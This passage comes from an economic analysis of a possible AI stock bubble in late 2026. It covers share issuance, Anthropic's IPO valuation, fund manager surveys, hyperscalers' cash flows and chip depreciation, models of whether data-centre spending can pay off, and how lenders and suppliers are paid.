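In February, Lamont was reassured by $1 trillion of buybacks. That total presumably didn't subtract new share issues, since he now puts net buybacks for the year to November 2025 at only $69 billion. New issues had therefore come closer to offsetting buybacks by February than the $1 trillion figure suggested.

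*The smart money is selling equity*, Lamont's November post for Acadian Asset Management, puts net issuance at 3.1% of the value of the US market, still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX, which went public in June, the figure is about 0.25%, because Lamont's method counts the company's entire value at the time as newly issued. Counting the full value makes sense for measuring how many shares the public can now trade or will soon be able to, but less sense as a sign of what insiders think, because SpaceX's owners kept nearly all of their shares. Lamont called the question "tough" and said that one company was not enough to make a wave.

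The remaining $192 billion is also concentrated in a few companies. The Magnificent Seven (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) bought back a net $144 billion of shares in the year to November 2024 but sold a net $276 billion in the latest year. If both of Lamont's figures use the same method, all other companies except SpaceX were still buying back about $84 billion, so executives across the economy are not rushing to sell. Most of the change comes from companies with AI infrastructure to pay for, including Alphabet, which raised $85 billion from a share sale in June, and Meta, which has announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion.

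Lamont said companies may be selling shares because they think the shares are overpriced or because they need money for data centres, but he wasn't sure which. Comparing share sales with borrowing can help distinguish the two. A company that needs money and thinks its shares are underpriced would rather borrow, so when a company that could easily borrow sells shares instead, that is some evidence that it finds the price attractive. Hyperscalers have also been borrowing heavily, which makes this evidence weaker than if they were only selling shares.

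Jonas Goltermann of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), notes that share sales also surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and that markets fell afterwards each time. Three cases are suggestive at best. But new shares can push prices down regardless of what the sellers believe, as they would in Harrison and Kreps's example. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, GMO's latest quarterly letter, Inker and Pease (2026) ask whether the growing supply of shares, rather than weaker demand for AI, could end this boom.

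### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on 19 November, the first major AI laboratory to do so. According to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had originally proposed, and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that US share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day.

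For a buyer at that value to earn 10% a year for ten years without dividends, $1.75 trillion must grow to 1.75 × 1.1¹⁰, or about $4.54 trillion. If investors in 2036 pay 25 times earnings, Anthropic will need an annual profit of about $182 billion by then. The table repeats the calculation for other share prices, including about $85. The shares had fallen to that price two days after the listing, according to *Heads they win. Tails you lose* by the commentator Blakeley (2026).

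| Price per share | Value of the company | Yearly profit needed if shares trade at 25 times earnings in 2036 | If they trade at 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (sale price) | $1.49 trillion | $155 billion | $258 billion |
| $85 (21 November) | $1.53 trillion | $159 billion | $265 billion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.75 trillion | $182 billion | $303 billion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $2.01 trillion | $208 billion | $347 billion |

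These figures are too low if Anthropic keeps issuing shares, for example to pay staff or meet its large computing commitments. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, the $182 billion becomes $221 billion, because the profit is split among more shares.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $44 billion at a yearly rate. If its profit margin eventually reaches 30%, a profit of $182 billion would require about $605 billion of revenue, nearly fourteen times the current rate. Reaching that would take a decade of 30% annual growth. Xinhua reports that revenue in the first nine months was up about 1,200% from a year earlier, or roughly thirteenfold. Growth could be much slower than that and still justify the current price, provided Anthropic avoids the price competition that interchangeable models could bring.

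The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, compared with $25.1 billion for the same period of 2025. Much of this was probably an accounting charge rather than cash spent, since the 2025 loss exceeded the roughly $18 billion that Chancellor lists Anthropic as raising from its founding to the end of 2025. The loss is weak evidence of whether the business will be profitable, and nobody can yet check the assumed 30% margin against the company's record.

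Whether the price is too high depends on how likely one thinks the required growth is. A buyer at $97.17 might think Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of making $400 billion a year by 2036 and will otherwise make $100 billion. The probability-weighted average is $175 billion, slightly short of the target. This buyer would probably be disappointed, but the price would still be nearly fair. As Pástor and Veronesi argued, uncertainty about growth can support a high price in this way.

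The price may also reflect who can trade. Anthropic sold 980 million of its roughly 18 billion shares, or about 5% of the company. With so few shares available, pessimists may struggle to borrow any to sell short, as in Miller's argument. If he is right, the price should also fall as early shareholders become free to sell. A drop from $97 to $85 in two days fits that prediction, but shares in general were falling too.

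Lamont told Lichtenberg that a successful Anthropic IPO, followed by hundreds of smaller ones at perhaps five a week, would help move him from 70% to certainty. Anthropic raised a record amount, but someone who bought at the opening price had lost about 24% by 21 November. If Lamont counts the whole company as newly issued, the listing raises net issuance from 3.1% of the market to about 5%, above its 2021 peak. SpaceX, Anthropic and all other companies together sold about $350 billion of shares for cash, less than 0.5% of the market.

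### What usually follows a steep rise

*Bubbles for Fama* (Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, 2019) examines what happened after price rises in US industries from 1926 to 2014, without trying to decide which rises were justified. It identifies 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices crashed, falling by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Crashes were more common after larger rises, occurring about a fifth of the time when an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points and about four-fifths of the time when it had beaten it by 150.

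On average, though, returns after a rise were not unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. If a $100 share is equally likely to fall to $60 or rise to $160 in a year, its average return is 10%, so it may be fairly priced despite an even chance of a 40% crash. A high risk of a crash is therefore weaker evidence of overvaluation than it looks. The three economists' work on crashes does partly answer Fama's objection on its own terms, because measuring a crash doesn't require a model of fundamental value.

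Industries were more likely to crash if their share prices had become more volatile, the rise had sped up and companies had issued more shares. The finding on share issues gives some independent support to Lamont's third sign, and the wild swings in chip shares in the spring would also count as a warning.

William Goetzmann of Yale reached a calmer conclusion in *Bubble Investing* (2015), a study of national stock markets since the start of the twentieth century. Markets that doubled in value gave back the gains only about one time in ten. Whole markets are more diversified than industries, so they should crash less often, and they can double when a country recovers from a war or a depression. AI shares seem closer to the industry cases. Grantham's claim that big bubbles always burst covers a different set of cases, which GMO selects by their distance from a long-term trend instead of by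 the speed of the rise.

By 19 October, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had fallen about 24% from its highs in June, while the S&P 500 was still up for the year. *Bubbles for Fama* would not count a fall of that size as a crash. It also shows that one part of the AI industry can drop sharply without the whole market falling. Asian chipmakers' shares fell too, and on 13 October Samsung and SK Hynix pulled the main Asian share index down to its lowest level since August.

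*Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) describes research that finds a serious risk of a correction whether or not there is a speculative bubble. For a pension fund that needs its money in two years, knowing about that risk may be more useful than knowing whether there is a bubble.

### Tests for explosive prices

A rational bubble has to grow at the rate of return investors require, so sooner or later it should make prices accelerate away from dividends. Economists test for this by asking whether a price follows a pattern such as

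priceₜ = μ + δ × priceₜ₋₁ + other terms

where priceₜ is today's price, priceₜ₋₁ is yesterday's and μ is a constant. If δ is 1, price changes don't depend on how high the price already is. If δ is above 1, a higher price tends to lead to bigger rises, and the series is called explosive. The tester repeats the estimate as each new day of data arrives and dates the start of an episode to the day when the evidence for δ above 1 becomes strong enough.

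Older versions of the test assume that volatility is constant. Shares such as Nvidia's go through calm and turbulent periods, and a turbulent period can look like explosive growth. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) allows volatility to change over time and uses different thresholds for the start and end of an episode. It applies this version of the test to the daily share prices of twelve companies (the Magnificent Seven, TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir), concentrating on the years since 2020.

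They find explosive episodes in many of these shares, though fewer than the older test does. Tesla's episode ran from June 2020 to March 2021 and Nvidia's from January to August 2024. In the current cycle, the evidence is strongest for Alphabet and TSMC. The choice of companies makes some positive results likely, because the twelve were among the most valuable in March 2026, and companies usually become that valuable after their shares have risen a lot.

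Sarkar and Wells call these episodes bubbles, but not in the strict sense of overvaluation sustained by the expectation of resale. Their test uses only prices, so it can't distinguish a bubble from a rapid improvement in the business. If profits accelerate, or investors learn that they soon will, a fair price accelerates too. Nvidia's data-centre sales were soaring in 2024 along with its share price.

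The test can also miss a real bubble. In the earlier example of a share worth $100 that trades at $130, the $30 bubble grows by 10% a year, but the price rises only 2.3% in the first year, to $133. After nine years it is still rising by about 4% a year. No test would pick out such a slow rise, even though from the start buyers are paying 30% too much and relying on resale.

The end of an episode also does not have to mean a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's episode to August 2024, but its shares reached about $147 that November, and in March 2026 it was the most valuable of the twelve companies. Their method also dates the start of the dot-com episode in the Nasdaq index to April 1995. The index never fell back to that month's level, even at the bottom of the crash in 2002. Prices had started to accelerate, but an investor who bought then and held on did not overpay. The test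 is more useful for choosing which shares and dates to examine than for deciding whether a price was too high.

Economists at London Business School and Cambridge compared current conditions with 170 years of financial journalism and put the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026 at as much as 97%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). Other methods in the study gave lower estimates. Journalism can show whether people are talking as they did before past crashes, so this evidence is more relevant to Lamont's second sign than to the value of the companies.

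### What fund managers think

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. From 6 to 12 November, it surveyed 169 of them, who together manage $461 billion, according to Eastmoney's *BofA Global Fund Manager Survey* (2026). The questions distinguish the two claims behind the word "bubble" more clearly than most public discussion does.

Among fund managers surveyed, 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely but serious threat to markets, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026). A month earlier the share was 23%, and the leading worry was a rise in bond yields, as Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) shows. The 34% is not the share of managers who think there is a bubble, because each manager picks only one risk. It leaves out those who think there is a bubble but fear something else more, and it includes those who chose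 a bubble because it would be disastrous, even though they think it unlikely.

Al Bayan's *Biggest Cut in Funds' Bets on Technology Shares in 20 Years* (2026) reports that 38% of the fund managers surveyed said companies were spending too much on AI. In the same survey, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Bank of America also asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, and the most common answer, at 38%, was hyperscalers' bonds.

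In the October survey, about 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to JRJ's *BofA Survey Sounds 'Crowding Alarm'* (2026). Yet the proportion of managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark exceeded the proportion holding less by 37 percentage points, the widest gap since August 2020. Some of the managers who expected a bubble may have planned to ride it, as the informed traders do in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, although the survey doesn't show that the same people gave both answers.

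By November that gap had fallen to 12 points, the biggest monthly drop since June 2006. The measure counts managers and ignores how much each one holds, so the drop doesn't mean they moved a quarter of their money out of technology. They had also just been through the sell-off of 30 October, so their answers may reflect falling prices more than new information about AI. With about 170 people answering, a percentage like 34% could be off by seven points in either direction by chance.

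Fund managers still held more technology shares than their benchmarks, and only 3% expected a recession. They kept 3.6% of their assets in cash, which Bank of America called "uber-low". Landoni and Wang find it plausible that technology companies are highly priced despite investors' doubts about their AI spending. If so, some of these companies may resemble the hypothetical cloud company whose managers overbuild while its investors see the mistake.

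## Whether the data centres can earn back their cost

Company accounts are a more direct check on AI spending than surveys of fund managers, because they show how much cash the companies have spent, what cloud customers pay and how many years each company expects to use a chip. But most of the chips and buildings are new, and whether they earn back their cost depends mainly on revenue from 2027 onwards.

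### More cash going out than coming in

Three of the four biggest spenders now put more into buildings and equipment than their businesses bring in.

| Company and period | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Spending as a share of operating cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, third quarter 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion | 121% |
| Meta, third quarter 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion | 106% |
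| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | –$42.4 billion | 125% |

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives the Alphabet figures. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) gives Meta's free cash flow, and its *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) gives Meta's capital spending. Amazon (2026) reports free cash flow over twelve months, which evens out the effect of the Christmas season. Meta's operating cash and Amazon's capital spending are calculated from the other figures.

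Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, although it spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, including equipment on long leases, according to Cailian Press's *Microsoft Beats Expectations Across the Board* (2026). Oracle is probably the most financially stretched of the five. Wachter and Wachter put its 2026 capital spending at $65 billion, almost as much as its $67 billion of revenue, so cash from operations can't cover all of it.

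Alphabet's 121% makes its position look worse than it is. Operating profit rose 30%, but operating cash fell 13%, mostly because $17.4 billion was tied up in items such as inventory, tax payments and unpaid customer bills. Without that, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026 Alphabet spent 104% of its operating cash, which is a fairer guide. Still, its capital spending more than doubled in a year, while nine-month operating cash grew 13%.

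Negative free cash flow is weak evidence of overinvestment, though. The five-year version of the data hall described earlier costs $100 million, earns $30 million a year and is worth $13.7 million more than it costs. If a company builds one hall in its first year and doubles the number it builds each year, in the fifth year it pays $1.6 billion for 16 new halls, while its 15 existing halls earn $450 million. Free cash flow is minus $1.15 billion, and it gets worse each year the doubling continues, even though every hall is a good investment. A company with positive free cash flow could also be wasting advertising profits on halls worth less than they cost. Negative free cash flow does show that the company now depends on lenders and shareholders to keep building at this pace.

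Reported profit is a poor guide to whether the data centres can earn back their cost, because most of that cost hasn't been deducted from it yet. Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation in the quarter, about a sixth of its capital spending. According to S&P Global (2026), around 60% of its planned 2026 spending goes on servers. If Alphabet kept spending $200 billion a year, with the same share going on servers, and wrote them off over six years, yearly depreciation on servers alone would eventually reach $120 billion. Its total depreciation now runs at about $33 billion a year, and its operating profit at about $162 billion.

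### Counting the revenue once

No cloud company fully reports what it earns from AI. The closest substitute is total cloud revenue, and most of its recent growth presumably comes from AI.

| Business | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $33.0 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $15.1 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
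| Total | $70.5 billion | $109.9 billion | 56% |

The three businesses together take in $39 billion more per quarter than they did a year ago, or $157 billion more at a yearly rate. Amazon's growth was its fastest in nearly five years, and chief executive Andy Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

The AI developers have grown faster from a smaller base. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about thirteen times what it was a year earlier. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above revenue over the past twelve months.

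Adding the AI developers' revenue to the cloud providers' counts some of the money twice. Suppose customers pay Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of that for computing. The two companies report $160 of revenue between them, but users have spent only $100. If Anthropic also raises $50 from investors and spends it on computing from Amazon, Amazon's revenue rises to $110, which is more than users have paid.

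The overlap between the revenues of cloud companies and AI laboratories is large enough to matter. Amazon names OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements, and it sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. A company that buys Claude there may add to the revenue of both Amazon and Anthropic. Ifeng's *Free Cash Flow Turns Negative for the First Time* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, listed AI laboratories first among the sources of "extraordinary demand".

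Some of the return on AI never appears as AI revenue. Meta has no large cloud business, but its advertising revenue rose 26% to $63.1 billion in the quarter, with 10% more ads shown and a 14% higher price per ad. The company partly credits its AI recommendation systems. The gains haven't yet paid for the spending, since Meta (2026) also reported that costs rose 68% and operating profit fell 37%, to $13.0 billion. Gerut (2026) notes in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that legal settlements account for some of the extra cost, so the fall in profit overstates the effect of AI spending.

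### Three years or six

A company spreads the cost of a chip over the chip's useful life. Suppose it spends $100 billion on data centres, with $60 billion going on chips and $40 billion on buildings that last 20 years. Depreciation on the buildings is $2 billion a year. Chips that last six years add $10 billion a year, for a total of $12 billion, while chips that last three years add $20 billion, for a total of $22 billion.

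A business that earns $30 billion a year from these data centres after running costs would report a profit of $18 billion in the first case and $8 billion in the second. The cash is the same, because the company paid for the chips on delivery. The cases differ in when the company records that cost and whether it has to buy another $60 billion of chips in year four.

The lifespan of chips matters more as chips take up a larger share of spending. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on short-lived equipment, up from half the year before. On $100 billion of spending, that shift raises the gap in annual depreciation between a three-year and a six-year lifespan from about $8 billion to $12.5 billion.

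Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers were depreciating their equipment over too many years, given that Nvidia releases something better every two or three. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion over 2026–2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers' assumptions of four to six years reflected how long they used the chips, and that chips it released in 2020 were still running at high utilisation. Hyperscalers also disagree with one another. In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

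Burry and Nvidia are partly talking about different things. A chip can run for six years but earn most of its money in the first three. Suppose rents on the $60 billion of chips fall 25% a year. To earn 10% on the purchase over six years, the owner needs about $23.4 billion after running costs in the first year, $9.9 billion in the fourth and $5.5 billion in the sixth. Depreciation in the accounts is $10 billion every year, so the owner reports a large profit at first and a loss from the fourth year on. Nvidia would be right that the old chips were still busy and worth running, but the early reported profits would also be too high, as Burry argues.

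Rental prices for older chips are therefore better evidence than either side's accounting. Amazon cut the price of renting servers with Nvidia chips by up to 45% in June 2025, then raised the price of some reserved blocks of chips by about 15% in January 2026. A shortage can evidently push rents back up even on older chips. But both changes came before most of the chips bought in 2026 were running, so they are weak evidence of what those chips will earn in 2029.

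Scarce power can shorten a chip's useful life even while customers still want it. Suppose a data hall has a fixed power supply, and its old chips earn $60 million a year after running costs. New chips using the same power would earn $200 million a year and cost $300 million, or about $95 million a year spread over four years at a 10% return. That leaves $105 million a year, more than the old chips earn, so the owner should replace them regardless of the useful life assumed in the accounts. If power were plentiful, the owner could keep the old chips and add the new ones.

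### Two rough payback tests

AWS is the easiest business to test because Amazon reports its profit separately. Its quarterly operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, an increase of $25.6 billion at an annual rate. AWS accounted for about 65% of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter. The same share of the past year's total would be $137 billion, and a 10% return on that would be $13.7 billion. The increase in AWS's annualised profit exceeds that return by $11.9 billion.

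That assumes the useful life in the accounts is right. If 60% of the $137 billion went on chips, and they last three years instead of six, the yearly charge rises by $13.7 billion, and AWS goes from a comfortable return to a shortfall of nearly $2 billion. The test is crude because some of the extra profit comes from ordinary services and earlier investment, and some of the chips bought that year weren't running yet, so Amazon was neither earning anything on them nor charging depreciation.

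The second test covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together. Wachter and Wachter list their combined capital spending as $155 billion in 2022, before the boom, and forecast $1,090 billion for 2027. The test assumes that all spending above the 2022 level is for AI, that it is split 60–40 between chips and buildings as before, and that the required return is 10%. Each $100 billion then has to bring in about $18.5 billion a year after running costs if chips last six years, or about $28.8 billion if they last three.

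| Spending above the 2022 level | Yearly cash needed, six-year chips | Yearly cash needed, three-year chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2026: about $900 billion | $166 billion | $259 billion |
| 2024–2027: about $1.8 trillion | $339 billion | $528 billion |

If half of AI revenue is left after running costs, which is a guess, users would have to pay between $330 billion and $520 billion a year to earn back the spending up to 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, which was running at $100 billion a year in July, is a fifth to a third of that. The actual gap is smaller, because Microsoft, Google and others also sell AI products and some of the return comes through advertising. If revenue doubled each year, which is much slower than Anthropic's recent growth, the gap would close in about two years. But by then the companies will have spent the amount in the second row of the table, and probably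 more. Ifeng reports that Alphabet expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, compared with the $255 billion Wachter and Wachter assumed.

Like Wang and Chen's payback test, neither of these counts business that a company would have lost by not building.

### Sold out, and short of power

For now, customers seem to take whatever the cloud companies can install. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". That pace is more than two million chips a year. Alphabet was so short of capacity in the summer that it rented some from other companies at a higher cost than its own, which S&P Global reported would put modest pressure on its profit margin.

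Orders also far exceed what the companies can deliver. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show $677 billion of contracted business that it hasn't yet delivered, up 73% in a year, although that includes ordinary software subscriptions. Wallstreetcn's report on Amazon's investor call (2026) puts the AWS backlog at $578 billion, about three years of revenue at its current rate.

The value of a backlog depends on whether the customers can pay. Wachter and Wachter base their forecast of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use a combined seven gigawatts of its chips. Those companies will pay out of revenue if their sales keep growing, and otherwise out of money they still have to raise. The cloud companies' own obligations are firmer. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend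 past 2031.

A shortage also doesn't show that the price covers the cost. A bakery that sells loaves for $1 when they cost $2 to make will have a queue. If AI developers sell access below cost to win customers, and investors cover the losses, computing will be scarce for as long as investors are willing to do so. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year, which suggests that Amazon isn't selling computing below cost. The margin doesn't show whether Amazon's largest AI customers are selling their own services below cost.

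Some equipment is also idle, but the main reported cause is a lack of electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips sitting in inventory because he didn't have enough powered buildings to plug them into. Cailian Press describes a shortage of computing that has held back Microsoft's AI business for several years, so customers were presumably waiting to use those chips.

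Delays in installing chips cost money even when demand is certain. In the example where rents fall by 25% a year, $60 billion of chips that spend their first six months in a warehouse lose nearly $11 billion in value, because those are the months when they would have earned the most. A company can therefore overinvest in chips and underinvest in power while its customers still complain of a shortage. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. That could be chips waiting to be installed, or it could be goods awaiting delivery, since Alphabet now sells complete systems built on its own chips.

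### What the companies must believe

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to make sense, rather than whether revenue will cover it. They use revealed preference, inferring what people believe from what they do. A for-profit company that spends this much must expect a return that covers the cost.

In their model the AI sector's output depends on its capital, K, and its productivity, z. Companies add capital until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover the return investors require, r, and the share that wears out each year, δ:

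α × (z/K)^(1–α) = r + δ

Here α is capital's share of output, which they set at one-third. They set the return investors require, r, at 15% and depreciation, δ, at 25%, which assumes a four-year chip life, so each extra dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year. The left side depends only on the ratio of z to K, so if productivity z rises by a factor g, companies want g times as much capital K. One can therefore work out g from the spending without knowing what return investors require.

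Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they had 155/0.25, or $620 billion, of it. The model then squeezes 2024–2027 into one jump followed by three years of upkeep:

total spending = 620 × [δ + (g – 1) + 3δg]

The δ inside the brackets is the first year's wear on the old capital, g – 1 is the jump to the new level, and 3δg is three years of wear on the larger stock. Wachter and Wachter add up $2,452 billion of actual and projected spending over the four years, which gives a g of about 2.7. The companies replace $155 billion of old equipment, add about $1,050 billion to reach a stock of $1,670 billion, and spend about $1,250 billion maintaining it. If AI has made the sector less than 2.7 times as productive, the investment loses money.

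Some of the inputs are less certain than others. The 2027 figure is their own estimate, because no company has published a budget for that year. If spending stayed at the 2026 level instead, g would be about 2.4. A three-year chip life raises g to about 3.0 and a six-year life lowers it to 2.3, so the dispute about useful life matters less here than it does for AWS's profits. The starting point matters more, because some of the $155 billion went on warehouses and offices. If half of it did, and the same amount has gone there every year since, g would be about 4.4.

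They also calculate g for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor and built entirely for its own use. On this assumption, g ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This partly answers the objection that companies spend too much because each hopes to win the whole market, because even a company that expected to win would need a large jump in productivity to justify its budget.

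One boom of this size adds about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030, already far more than economists get by estimating which tasks AI can do. Wachter and Wachter suppose that 2029 and 2030 each have an even chance of bringing another boom as large, so there is a one-in-four chance of no further boom, a one-in-two chance of one and a one-in-four chance of two. If both booms come, which they call the singularity scenario, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 percentage points and AI makes up 39% of the economy.

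In the mildest scenario, there are no further booms, nobody has made a mistake about AI, and the data centres earn back their cost. The companies eventually need to spend only about $441 billion a year to replace what wears out, some 60% less than the $1,090 billion projected for 2027. The companies that sell chips and build data centres therefore lose more than half of these customers' orders, and anyone who had valued them on 2027 sales would have paid far too much.

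The calculation isn't evidence that the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter say it "does not establish that the boom has in fact occurred". Managers may be spending too much to race rivals or impress investors, or because they are too optimistic, as telecoms companies were about fibre in the late 1990s. Spending could also be too low if managers are cautious or companies are protecting a monopoly. The model does make a prediction that later data could contradict, which is that by the end of 2027 the AI sector will produce about $2.3 trillion a year, against roughly $870 billion before the boom. That sector includes more than AI products, because the calculation starts from everything the five companies spent in 2022.

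### A prediction of failure, one year on

The economist Servaas Storm thinks the spending can't pay off under any reasonable forecast. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, gives four reasons why the "scaling" strategy, which means making models better by adding data, chips and data centres, must fail:

- Customers won't pay enough to cover more than $5 trillion of data centres over five years, the cost of running models is rising faster than revenue, and Chinese competition will push prices down.
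- Companies will have to borrow enormous sums against chips that may be obsolete in two or three years.
- Shortages of workers, materials and grid connections will make it impossible to build the planned data centres in time.
- Bigger models are bringing smaller and smaller improvements, and general-purpose language models will never be reliable enough for important work.

He makes an exception for specialised systems, such as those that predict protein structures. He expects these to earn back their cost because they don't need data centres on this scale.

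The first argument has held up poorly so far. In the year since he wrote, Anthropic's revenue has grown about thirteenfold, and growth sped up at both AWS and Azure. AWS's operating profit rose faster than its sales, so its costs grew more slowly than its revenue. Anthropic's large losses leave the question open for the developers, and competition may still prove him partly right about them. Jassy expects six to eight models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, with most businesses using several. That would benefit a cloud company that rents out all of them, but make it hard for any one developer to charge much more than its costs.

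Progress in AI capabilities has contradicted Storm even more clearly. He cites a study in which leading models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters at the time, predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Storm's second argument looks stronger than it did. Three of the four biggest spenders now have negative free cash flow, and Alphabet covered its shortfall with $28.7 billion of new notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in one quarter. His claim about how soon chips become obsolete is still unsettled, because the chips companies bought in 2025 won't be three years old until 2028.

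His third argument conflicts with his first. If companies can't build data centres fast enough, computing stays scarce and the data centres that do open can charge more. Both arguments could still prove right, with a shortage now and a glut once the delayed projects are finished. Today's high rents and full order books would then be a poor guide to what later data centres earn, and the companies with the longest construction delays would be hit hardest.

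Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concludes that almost everyone, like Storm, expected too little. Superforecasters (people picked for their record of accurate predictions) and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts were closer but still guessed too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that about half a year early.

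This is good evidence against arguments that start from low expected revenue. It is weaker evidence that the spending is justified, because the spending also grew much faster than most people expected. Overinvestment depends on the forecasts of the people who set the budgets, and company leaders were the only group that Todd found slightly too optimistic. If a company plans its 2027 data centres for 20% more revenue than it receives, it has to cover the same depreciation with less money. If the chips last three years, that shortfall would turn many of the returns above into losses.

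## How lenders, suppliers and early shareholders are paid

If the data centres planned for 2027 lose money, the people who chose to build them may not bear most of the loss. Nvidia and the banks that arrange the loans are paid long before a data centre earns back its cost. Early payment can be harmless, as when a roofer is paid before anyone knows whether the house will sell. It leads to overbuilding only if whoever puts up the money charges too little for the risk.

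### A losing project that someone still wants to build

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will be worth either 130 or 60, with equal odds. Its average value is 95, so an owner paying cash would expect to lose 5 and would not build it. But suppose the owner puts in 5, borrows the other 95 at no interest, and can walk away from the loan if the project fails.

| | Worth 130 | Worth 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
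| Owner | +30 | –5 | +12.5 |
| Lender | 0 | –35 | –17.5 |
| Both together | +30 | –40 | –5 |

The owner now wants to build because the lender takes most of the loss. A lender who understood the odds would ask for 130 back, since an even chance of receiving 130 or 60 averages the 95 it lent. The owner would then get nothing even in the good case, so they would drop the project. This kind of overbuilding therefore requires either a lender who underprices the risk or someone else who guarantees the loan.

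If the lender underprices the risk, the loan is overvalued. The lender records it at 95, but it is worth 77.5, the average of 95 and 60. The owner's shares are worth 17.5, the average of 35 and nothing. A buyer who pays 17.5 for them pays a fair price, so an analyst who looked only at the shares would miss the overvaluation.

A supplier may have good reason to offer a guarantee. Suppose 60 of the 100 goes on chips that cost the chip designer 20 to supply, and the designer promises to cover the lender's loss. The promise costs 17.5 on average, but the designer makes 40 on the chips, so it comes out 22.5 ahead. The lender is protected even if it charges no interest, and the owner builds. The guarantee is in effect a price cut of 17.5 that doesn't show in the price of the chips. It makes sense only if the designer would otherwise have lost the sale. If another customer would pay full price for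 the chips, the designer would be giving away 17.5.

### When each party collects

| Party | When it collects | What it can lose if demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | On delivery | Future orders, plus any guarantees it gave and any shares it holds in customers |
| Bank that arranges a loan | A fee when the deal closes | The part of the loan it hasn't sold on |
| Private credit fund | Interest for about five years, from which the manager takes a yearly fee | The unpaid loan, which falls on the fund's investors |
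| Neocloud | Rent, after paying its lenders | Everything its shareholders put in, before lenders lose anything |
| Venture investors and employees | When they sell shares | The shares they still hold |
| Insurers and pension funds | Interest, sometimes for decades | Whatever borrowers don't repay |

A bank that arranges a $10 billion loan for a 1% fee earns $100 million at closing. If it sells nine-tenths of the loan, it has $1 billion at risk. With a 5% chance of losing 40% of that, its expected loss is $20 million, so it profits from arranging loans it would not want to keep in full.

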